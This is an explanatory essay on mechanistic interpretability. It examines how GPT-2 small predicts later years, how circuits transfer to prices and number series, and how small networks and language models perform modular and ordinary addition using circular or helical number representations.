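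When Hanna and colleagues added up the effects of the top ten neurons, the total was an imperfect version of greater-than, favouring later end years for most start years but with a rough boundary. With the top 100 or 200 neurons, the logits consistently rose between YY and the year after it. Ten neurons are 0.3% of the MLP and 200 are 6.5%, so a small fraction of the layer produces much of the pattern, but no single part of the layer could be labelled "comparison". Hanna and colleagues report the same kind of summation in the other MLPs.

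These neurons are much less regular than the threshold detectors described earlier, because they overlap and some have effects that don't depend on the start year.

The logit lens could exaggerate these effects because it leaves out the rescaling that GPT-2 applies just before it computes the logits. Hanna and colleagues checked this by patching all ten neurons at once and measuring the actual change in the logits. The pattern was the same and only its size differed, so the summation is not an artifact of the logit lens.

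### Learned features

Neurons may not be the best units for describing what an MLP does, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead train a transcoder, a second network that takes the same input as the MLP and produces nearly the same output. It has many units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, which researchers hope will give each feature a clear meaning.

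*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied this method to MLP 10 and supported the main outline of the circuit. Information about the start year reached the most relevant features through a9.h1. The features whose activation varied most across 100 prompts with different start years responded to particular ranges of start years and raised the logits of the years that followed.

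A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, but the researchers needed many more neurons to match it. This advantage disappeared at the 24th feature, which raised all the years about equally and made the results worse. The researchers chose both features and neurons by how much their activation varied. Hanna and colleagues had instead ranked neurons by their effect on the score, so the comparison may underestimate what a few well-chosen neurons can do.

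The interpretability company Goodfire published another re-analysis, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, on 11 June 2025. It used a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features across the 12 layers. Each feature reads the input of one MLP and contributes to the output of that MLP and every later one. The transcoder's token accuracy was only 59%, but when analyzing individual prompts, Goodfire added a correction that restored the original MLP outputs.

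Goodfire selected its features with one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten tokens with the highest logits, it took the 16 features that influenced the token most. It then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and recorded how much each feature raised or lowered the model's score for each possible end year. It also collected the ordinary texts that activated each feature most. The table describes six of the features that Goodfire picked by hand as clear or interesting.

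| Feature | Start years for which it has an effect | End years it raises | Texts that activate it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | No clear pattern | Above 12, especially above 60 | Later years in passages full of dates |
| 407684 | No restriction reported | Above about 15 | Just before the largest number in a series, including prices and percentages |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 | Just before larger numbers in that range |
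| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 | Just before numbers under 30 |
| 402486 | Under 27 | Low numbers | Just before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years | Just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons" |

Feature 407684 is the best evidence that the model uses something more general than knowledge about dates. It responds to prices, percentages and measurements as well as years, which could help explain why the model's skill carries over to price ranges. But it mostly raises the scores of large numbers, which works well when the war starts in 1711 but poorly when it starts in 1790. Feature 425104 has the same weakness and can raise the score of 62 when the start year ends in 90.

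Features 461858 and 349410 are much narrower. Goodfire says features like 349410 look more like special-case lookups than anything in the 2023 results does. Feature 402486 works against the task by favouring small numbers after small start years, though this might be because many events are short.

The parity feature, 399423, is harder to connect with the task, because wars that begin in odd years don't have to end in even ones. But it was the sixth most influential of 146 features on the logit of 20. Goodfire thinks it represents opposition in general, including both odd and even and "right or wrong". This is interesting, but it is a lot to infer from a pattern of logits and a few texts. Other features raise the logits of multiples of 5, or of numbers ending in 2 when the start year ends in 1, and neither rule determines which of two years is later.

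Goodfire's results are therefore less tidy than the 2023 results, in which the effects of the three most important neurons in MLP 10 depended clearly on the start year. Some of Goodfire's highest-ranked features barely depend on the start year, others respond to only a few start years, and several have no obvious counterpart among the neurons.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from the difference in methods. For example, the highest-ranked feature for the end year 18 is in layer 8, although MLP 8 has only a small direct effect on the answer in the 2023 account. These results needn't conflict, because a cross-layer feature in layer 8 also contributes to the outputs of MLPs 9 to 11. Goodfire's measure therefore includes effects that Hanna and colleagues would attribute to the later layers. The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues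 that this is a general problem, because training favors using few features, which makes these transcoders more likely to skip intermediate steps that the original model takes.

The features may also depend on the particular transcoder. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders for more recent models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In the later layers, features that closely matched a single neuron often accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. The remaining features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's computation less well. They did not test GPT-2, but their results are a reason to trust a feature more when it closely matches a single neuron. Goodfire's strangest features are the ones that seem to lack a matching neuron.

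Goodfire points out two further limits. For many features, the measured effects on the logits didn't match the texts that activated them. For example, feature 349410 affects the end year only when the start year is 11, yet it activates on ordinary text containing many other numbers. The analysis also used a single prompt, so it may have included features that matter for little besides 1711. Averaging over many prompts would have removed them.

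The single prompt makes the narrow features difficult to interpret. Goodfire suspects that there are many more like 461858, each handling a small range of numbers and active for different prompts. If they cover all the start years, the model may rely on a set of local rules, and if most are as narrow as 349410, those rules would be close to a lookup table. Features chosen with 1711 can't show whether either is true, because a feature active only for start years around 80 would not have been selected.

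## What happens when the circuit meets new prompts?

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit using a single sentence pattern, so it might have worked only on sentences about how long something lasted. They then gave GPT-2 small other prompts, nearly all of which also stop just before a two-digit number. For most of these, they checked whether the model's numbers were suitable and whether the circuit was responsible for them. In the table, recovery is the share of the full model's performance that remained when they patched everything outside the circuit, as before.

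| Prompt | Right answer | What GPT-2 small predicted | Did it use the year circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NOUN started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Above YY | Above YY | Yes, 98.8% recovery |
| The price of that LUXURY GOOD ranges from 17YY to 17 (in dollars) | Above YY | Above YY, less reliably | Yes, 88.9% recovery |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Above YY | Above YY | Partly: 67.8% recovery, or 90.3% with MLP 7 and two more heads |
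| 17YY is smaller than 17 | Above YY | Always YY | No |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Below YY | Numbers on both sides of YY, about equally | No |
| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17 | 05 | Often one more than the last number | No |
| The NOUN ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Below YY | Above YY | Yes, over 90% recovery |
| The NOUN lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Below YY | Above YY, less reliably | Yes, over 90% recovery |
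| Random years from one century, then the century again | Any number | Mostly above the last number if the series is short, evenly split by 20 numbers | Yes, no recovery figure |
| The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year | The same or a later century, or a later year in full | Valid answers, with 89% of the probability | Not tested |

### Where the skill carries over

The smallest change replaces "lasted from" with "started in" and "ended in", and the circuit recovers almost all of the model's performance. The price prompts are a bigger change because they contain no events or years. The goods include a scarf, a bike and a plant, and GPT-2's training text probably had few examples of a scarf priced between 1,732 and 1,745 dollars. The circuit still accounts for most of the model's performance on these prompts.

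The figures for these two prompts are a little uncertain. An appendix reports both recoveries as above 90%, which doesn't match the 88.9% in the main text. One of the appendix's figure captions also gives a different second prompt, "The NOUN happened in 17YY. Some years later, it is now the year 17", so the appendix and the main text may describe different experiments.

The original circuit is not enough for the rising series, which contains no words. Path patching showed that MLP 8 also relies on MLP 7 for this prompt, and that MLP 7 relies on heads a7.h11 and a6.h1. The conference poster by Hanna and colleagues lists a6.h1 in the year circuit, which would explain why Haklay and colleagues count eight heads instead of seven. If the poster is right, the series needs only one new head, a7.h11. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found something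 similar in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John". On altered prompts, the model reuses the core components and adds some input connections.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) tested the price and series prompts without favouring the original circuit. They used an automatic method to find a separate circuit for each kind of prompt, keeping at least 85% of the model's performance, and then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The price circuit had 300 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the series circuit had 200.

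The circuits for wars, prices and series all worked well on one another's prompts, while circuits for most pairs of unrelated tasks had almost no success when swapped. Any two of the three circuits shared at least 60% of their combined components, but only about 40% of their combined connections. The model therefore uses many of the same components for these tasks but does not always connect them in the same way.

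Running circuits on each other's tasks is better evidence than counting the components they share. The same researchers found a 58% overlap in components between the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". The category circuit achieved 61% of the target performance on capitals, but the capital circuit achieved only 20% on categories.

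Their measurements also put the 67.8% in a better light. On a similar rising series, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 0.90, higher than its 0.81 on the sentences about duration. When the start number ended in 01, the score fell to -0.75. If the 2023 series behaves the same way and the 67.8% is a simple ratio of scores, the original circuit scored about 0.61. Measured from the score of a model with the wrong start number, its recovery is

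$$\frac{0.61 + 0.75}{0.90 + 0.75} \approx 82\%$$

A high recovery can also be misleading. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that a circuit can score well on another task because it leaves out components that work against the answer. This may happen even on the original sentences, where the circuit had a sharper cutoff than the full model. A recovery of 98.8% therefore means the circuit can nearly match the full model's score, but some components outside it might still support the answer while others work against it.

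The transfer tests also go no finer than whole MLPs. Hanna and colleagues examined individual neurons only for the original sentences. The model could use one group of neurons in MLP 10 for years and a different group for prices, and both prompts would still appear to use MLP 10. Goodfire found only one feature that responds to prices and percentages as well as years, but it suggests some sharing below the level of whole MLPs.

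The shared attention heads are even weaker evidence, because a head that copies information can be useful for many tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 medium, most of the heads that copy the answer when the model picks a name also copy it when the model names an object's colour, but this overlap doesn't show that the two tasks require the same reasoning.

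### Where it does not

GPT-2 small always completes "17YY is smaller than 17" with YY. It can produce larger numbers from the same start number after a sentence about prices, so the numbers probably don't cause the failure. A plausible explanation is that the model copies the YY that followed the earlier "17", but it doesn't do this in the sentence about the war, which also contains an earlier "17" followed by YY.

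In the falling series, the right answer is below YY, but the model spreads its probability over numbers above and below YY. It seems to detect that the series isn't rising, because it no longer favours larger numbers, though it doesn't favour smaller ones either.

The next number in the series 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703 is 1705. Hanna and colleagues tested series like this one, varying the last number and the size of the step, which was always more than 1. The model often answered with the last number plus one. It seems to be misapplying a different learned operation. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads, in models of many sizes, that turn a number, month or day into the next one. A model that used such a head without working out the step would give 04 as the last two digits here instead of 05.

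According to Hanna and colleagues, GPT-2 small handled all three of these prompts with entirely different heads and MLPs from those in the year circuit. This is hard to reconcile with *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023), which studied similar tasks in the same model. Its prompts contained rising sequences of numerals, number words or months. In one, three people are born in February, March and April, and the model has to supply the month for a fourth. Heads a7.h11 and a9.h1 and MLP 9 were important for all three kinds of sequence. Removing a9.h1 from the circuit cut performance by 28% to 43%, and removing MLP 9 cut it by more than 90%.

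Head a9.h1 and MLP 9 also belong to the year circuit, and a7.h11 is one of the heads it needs for the rising series. GPT-2 therefore seems to use some of the same components to find the exact next term and to find any later number, at least when the step is one. The two results could both be right if GPT-2 uses other components for larger steps, though its tendency to add one makes that less likely. Lan and colleagues worked with whole MLPs rather than individual neurons, so the two tasks may also use different neurons within MLP 9.

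### Larger numbers where smaller ones belong

Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small predicts years after 1732, even though the war must have started in 1732 or earlier. The circuit is responsible for this mistake, since patching its components with signals from the 01 prompts improved the answers.

Years BC count down, so a war that began in 732 BC and ended in the same century must have ended in a year with a smaller number. The model again favours larger numbers, though less reliably than in the previous prompt. It may be less reliable because "BC" weakens the circuit's response, or because components outside the circuit favour smaller numbers. A recovery of over 90% doesn't rule out either explanation.

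Hanna and colleagues also tested the model on random series, which don't call for either a larger or a smaller number next. After a short series, the model mostly predicts numbers above the last one. The share below the last number rises smoothly as the series gets longer, reaching 50% by 20 numbers. The circuit was responsible for this behavior too, so predicting a larger number seems to be something like a default that stops applying once the series contains enough evidence against it.

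*Successor Heads* also reports a "greater-than bias": a language model was much more likely to answer with numbers larger than those in the prompt than with smaller ones. The bias probably comes from the training text, because people usually write the lower number of a range first and the start of an event before its end. A rule that the next number should be larger would therefore be right for most of the ranges GPT-2 saw in training. Hanna and colleagues leave open why the circuit activates on the wrong prompts.

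### Recognising the task and producing the numbers

To succeed on any of these prompts, the model has to detect from the wording that the prompt calls for a later number, and it has to produce numbers above the one it was given. GPT-2 small does both on the original sentences, so they can't separate the two abilities, but the new prompts partly can.

The successes with prices and the rising series show that recognition extends well beyond durations. One feature that Goodfire studied activated before a later date in Roman numerals, so the cue needn't involve digits. But "smaller than" doesn't activate the circuit, even though it clearly calls for a larger number. That failure counts against recognition but provides no evidence about production, because the model never used the circuit on that prompt.

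When the prompt gives the end year first, the model still produces numbers above YY, as the circuit normally does, but it fails to detect that the correct answer is an earlier year. The BC prompts are less clear evidence of the same failure.

GPT-2 may fail on the falling series because it doesn't detect that smaller numbers are needed, or because it detects this but has no means of producing them. Three of the tested prompts call for smaller numbers, and GPT-2 doesn't reliably produce them for any, which makes a missing operation quite plausible. But failing to detect the need each time would have the same effect, and path patching can't distinguish an operation the model lacks from one that no tested prompt activates.

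The earlier "quus"-style rule, "Give a larger number after a sentence about a range, and otherwise repeat the number", also predicts both errors in the sentences about end years and BC dates. It fails on the series, where the model favours larger numbers even without a sentence about a range and doesn't consistently repeat the last number. A clause for series would fix this, but a rule that needs a new clause for each kind of prompt starts to look like a list of cues.

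This is good evidence that GPT-2 small recognises the task by heuristics. The cues work for common ways of writing a range, but they fail on some prompts that call for a comparison and are triggered by others that don't. This evidence doesn't settle whether the operation that follows is also a heuristic.

Overgeneralisation does little to show whether the skill is an algorithm or a heuristic. Someone who is asked for the least common multiple of 119 and 544, and uses Euclid's method to get 17, has correctly carried out an algorithm that answers a different question. Similarly, when GPT-2 should give a start year but gives numbers above YY, it has still compared the numbers correctly. The mistake is evidence of a fault in what triggers the circuit, and it would look the same whether the trigger activated an algorithm, a set of threshold detectors or a table.

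If the stated domain is broadened to every prompt that calls for a later or an earlier year, the prompt "ended in 17YY and started in 17" is a further counterexample, so GPT-2 small has no algorithm for that domain.

GPT-2 small's failure to produce smaller numbers is more relevant to the operation itself. A model that placed all the years on a common scale could use it to pick earlier years as well as later ones by reversing the output. GPT-2 small shows no sign of doing this, which makes it less likely that the model has a general sense of order. It doesn't rule it out, because reversing the output may never have helped much during training.

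### A table that many sentences can reach

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is "something in between" memorisation and general mathematical ability. As evidence against pure memorisation, the circuit works in several contexts, and GPT-2 has to identify both the kind of task and the relevant number before it can answer. However, the ordered layout of the years had little measurable effect on performance, and the model can't handle related operations. They give "less-than" and "equal-to" as examples, although none of their prompts asks for an equal number. In their poster, they add that the circuit "may have memorized the greater-than response".

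The transfer results clearly rule out the possibility that GPT-2 memorised whole sentences. The original template alone allows up to 81,480 different prompts (120 nouns, seven centuries and 97 start years), and the price prompts add 20 goods that have nothing to do with dates. GPT-2 couldn't have memorised a separate answer for each prompt, and if it had, patching would not have found the same components at work in all of them.

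The lookup table that the circuit might contain would carry over to new contexts just as well as an algorithm would, because it doesn't need to store any sentences. The attention heads could deliver 32 from a sentence about a war, a price or a series, and the MLPs would retrieve the same entry each time. The table would also overgeneralise whenever the heads delivered a number from the wrong kind of sentence.

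Researchers have found a similar division of work in other transformers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied models that continue sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends on the symbol before it. One attention head recognises which set of probabilities a sequence follows. Models trained on only a few sets stored them and retrieved the right one, but generalised poorly to new sets. With more varied training data and enough capacity, the recognition head itself could generalise. So a model can recognise a task and then retrieve a stored table, and how widely the recognition works depends on the training.

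The table in GPT-2 small would need only 97 entries, one for each start number, if each entry covers all the possible outputs. The model never has to compare two numbers from the prompt, which contains only the lower limit. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), by contrast, a model receives two complete numbers that can vary independently and has to compare them. That model represents both in a shared plane, each along its own direction, and a straight line separates the cases in which the first is larger from those in which the second is.

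The neuron results fit neither a neat table nor a neat algorithm. If MLP 10's overlapping neurons form a table, it is compressed and spread across the layer. The transfer tests don't help decide between a table and an algorithm, because they change the words around the number but not the number itself.

"In between" is therefore a fair summary of GPT-2 small's behaviour, but it combines evidence about two things. The transfer to prices and series is evidence about how widely the model recognises the task. The doubtful role of the ordered layout and the lack of smaller numbers are evidence about the operation it performs. The behaviour would look "in between" if the model had a narrow lookup table with a broad trigger, which would be close to memorisation, or an exact comparison procedure with an unreliable trigger, which would be an algorithm that the model often misapplies.

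The pattern of successes and failures also describes only a model's outputs, and models with similar outputs can differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture on choosing between "Mary" and "John". All six were at least 98.9% accurate, but at the paper's main threshold, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer and each of the others needed two.

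To learn more about the operation, researchers would have to change the numbers, but Hanna and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that kept the original format and range of answers. In a prompt about the price of a scarf, as in one about the end of a war, GPT-2 has to complete "17" with a two-digit number. Those two-digit tokens are common in ordinary text, so GPT-2 had many chances during training to learn which ones tend to follow which.

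The prompt that stops before the century is their one test with a wider range of answers, but it does little to fill this gap because any century at least as late as the first one counted as valid. A model that repeated the "17" would have passed without comparing anything.

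## What does it look like when a network does learn an algorithm?

Researchers can learn more about a network's arithmetic if they choose the task themselves, train the network on some of the possible inputs and keep the rest for testing. The most studied task of this kind is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. To add two numbers modulo $n$, you divide their sum by $n$ and keep the remainder. For example, 5 plus 4 is 2 modulo 7.

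In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen, as a table of memorised sums would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

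By the end of training, the network probably made no mistakes. Its average loss on the unseen pairs was about 0.00000024. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, and that probability is at most one half when the network's top answer is wrong. A single mistake among the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs would therefore have raised the average to at least 0.00008.

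### Adding by rotation

The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Modulo 7, neighbouring numbers can be 51.4° apart, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

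It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $w = 2\pi k/n$, and the whole number $k$ is the frequency, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network then scores every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

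For each candidate $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants, so the network can store them as fixed weights. The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the lowest frequency gives the correct answer, 2, a score of 1, but it also gives 1 and 3 a score of 0.62 each. The network distinguishes 2 more clearly by adding up the scores from several frequencies.

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
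|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.22 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.90 | -0.5 |
| 4 | -0.22 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.5 |
| 5 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.5 |
| 6 | -0.90 | 0.62 | -0.22 | -0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives positive scores to two wrong answers, but these differ between frequencies, and only 2 has a positive score in every column.

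### Evidence that the network uses the procedure

The network learned a list of numbers for each of its 113 inputs, and these lists consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies. Later parts of the network use five of them. A weighted sum of cosine scores at those five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity.

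A formula can fit a network's signals without describing anything the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the signals directly. When they replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made performance much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%. When they removed the five frequencies from the signals the neurons send to the logits, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

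This is much stronger evidence than researchers have for GPT-2 small, which kept nearly all of its skill when Hanna and colleagues removed the ordered layout of the years.

Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to reconstruct how the network had learned. During the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training pairs without using the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric procedure but still did badly on unseen pairs. It then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Someone who tested only its answers after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had merely memorised the training pairs, even though it had already learned much of the algorithm.

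The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, because the trigonometric procedure needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint. But in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov found grokking in two-layer networks with no such constraint, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as a competition between two circuits that differ in efficiency, one that memorises and one that generalises.

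It is also unclear why training finds circles at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find a trigonometric solution just because one exists. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is that a network's random initial weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up using.

### The clock and the pizza

The trigonometric identities require multiplication, but the neurons in these networks only add up their inputs and turn negative totals into zero. Attention can multiply, because it scales the information it moves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore tested what happens without normal attention by training two transformers to add modulo 59, one ordinary and one whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight.

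They concluded that the ordinary transformer used Nanda's procedure, which they named the Clock, and that the other network used a different one, the Pizza. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The Clock then adds the two numbers' angles, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between their positions.

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For example, 5 + 4 and 1 + 1 both equal 2 modulo 7. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is at 231.4°, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is directly opposite, at 51.4°. The network only has to identify the line, which requires absolute values rather than multiplication, and its neurons can easily compute absolute values.

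The method works poorly when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have exactly the same midpoint as 2 and 8, even though the answers are 8 and 10. The Pizza's score for a candidate includes an extra factor for this:

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Modulo 7, 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 both equal 2, but at the lowest frequency the right answer scores 0.90 for 5 and 4 and only 0.22 for 3 and 6.

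When Zhong and colleagues restricted the second network to one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the pairs right with one circle and improved to 91.4% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The ordinary transformer got every pair right with three circles.

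A single pizza circle is therefore a heuristic, and the network becomes accurate by combining several.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the number is 10.

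This gives an exact answer because 91 is 7 times 13. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such factors, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each frequency favours a set of candidates that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one in every set. In the table above, the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 5, 6} and {0, 2, 4}, so the answer is 2.

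They tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Simple waves fitted the first-layer neurons very well in every design. The networks without attention could stay 100% accurate when such waves replaced the neurons in every layer. Transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer.

Their theory also predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, 10 randomly chosen frequencies for modulus 59, and 16 for modulus 590, are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by half the maximum score. A table of sums would need a hundred times as many entries for the larger modulus. The networks they trained followed the logarithmic pattern closely. The researchers could not explain why networks that learn their own number representations use so few frequencies,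 when simpler networks use every frequency available.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and looked at the signals entering the neurons. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the signals formed the filled disc expected from the Pizza rather than the Clock's thin ring.

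Networks may start with the same disc and still differ in how much the distance between the two numbers affects the final logits. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs the same distance apart, relative to its overall variation. A lower ratio means that distance matters more. The ratio was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with several different learning rules and measured ratios between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the Clock side.

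Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues call theirs an abstract template that can be implemented in different ways, and the networks do seem to share it. They differ at the level of detail in Zhong's formulas, which describe what happens to each pair. Every version still uses the same few steps for all pairs, unlike a lookup table.

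### Circles in language models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that a language model used circles for ordinary addition, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and so gives the model no obvious reason to use them. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.74% of the test problems correctly.

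Its logits contained strong waves that repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers, along with much longer ones. The long waves give the approximate size of the answer and the short ones give its last digit. For 15 plus 93, the long waves raise the logits of numbers around 108, and the wave of period 10 raises those of 98, 108 and 118. The size estimate can be several units off without causing a mistake.

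Zhou and colleagues removed the long or the short waves from different parts of the model and measured its accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes fitted the explanation. Without the long waves in its MLPs, it was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. It was wrong by less than 6 without the short waves in attention.

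The waves come from pre-training on ordinary text. The same model trained on addition alone had none and reached only 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2 small reached 54% when trained on addition alone, but 100% in all five attempts when it was given a pre-trained model's number representations and these were kept fixed. Ordinary text therefore seems to be enough to teach a model a useful way to represent numbers. Some of the strange features that Goodfire found in GPT-2 small's year circuit may be side effects of how the model represents numbers in general. They favoured even numbers, multiples of 5 or numbers ending in 2, which are patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

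Zhou and colleagues suspect that larger models add in the same way, partly because the models' wrong answers are usually off by a multiple of 10, as all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's were. This is weak evidence, though, because anyone who adds digit by digit and gets the tens wrong will also be off by a multiple of 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that nobody had fine-tuned for addition. When adding two numbers from 0 to 99 each, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. They propose that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100.

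To test whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers, researchers changed the first number in a problem, then patched in the model's signal for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34. Patching in only the nearest point on the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A general-purpose summary of the signal with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial curve by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

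They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 turn their helices into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that into an answer. This is close to what Nanda and colleagues found, but the account has larger gaps:

- Formulas based on the helix reproduce about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons.
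- Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLPs combine two helices into one. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities.
- The helix for the sum matters less in Llama 3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.
- For integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.
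- The patching tests used only problems that the model had answered correctly, so they say little about what happens when it fails.

Even if the account is right, GPT-J doesn't have an algorithm for two-digit addition as defined here, because it gets a fifth of the problems wrong. It may be using a sound procedure with too much noise, or the helix may be one of several methods it combines. Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models and concluded that they rely on a bag of heuristics.

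Newer results are mixed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes to find these waves while Llama was doing addition, then used the probes to change its answers to questions about cyclic concepts, which were not in the probes' training data. This is good evidence that Llama uses the waves. But the waves still had periods of 2, 5 and 10 on the cyclic questions, so Llama seems to do ordinary decimal addition even where clock arithmetic would be the natural method.

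*Beyond the Readout* (2026) argues that the circles are a visible sign of how models represent numbers, but that the calculation may not depend on them. It identified the directions in a model's signals that affect its answers, then checked which of them line up with the circles. The directions closest to the circles accounted for most of the effect in Llama 3.1-8B, but less than half of it in Gemma 4-12B.

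These findings also mostly concern numbers that fit in a single token, while longer sums need a way to carry from one digit to the next. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when language models add several numbers, their signals form clusters around the ten possible digits, and each cluster divides according to the carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit carry in a small transformer trained on multiplication, and suggests that their training data never required large language models to learn a systematic one.

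### How far the algorithm reaches

Nanda's network meets the definition of an algorithm for one domain, addition modulo 113 on the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It uses the same steps for pairs that weren't in its training data as for pairs that were. It also stores much less than a table would, since it needs only the positions of 113 numbers on five circles, or 565 in all.

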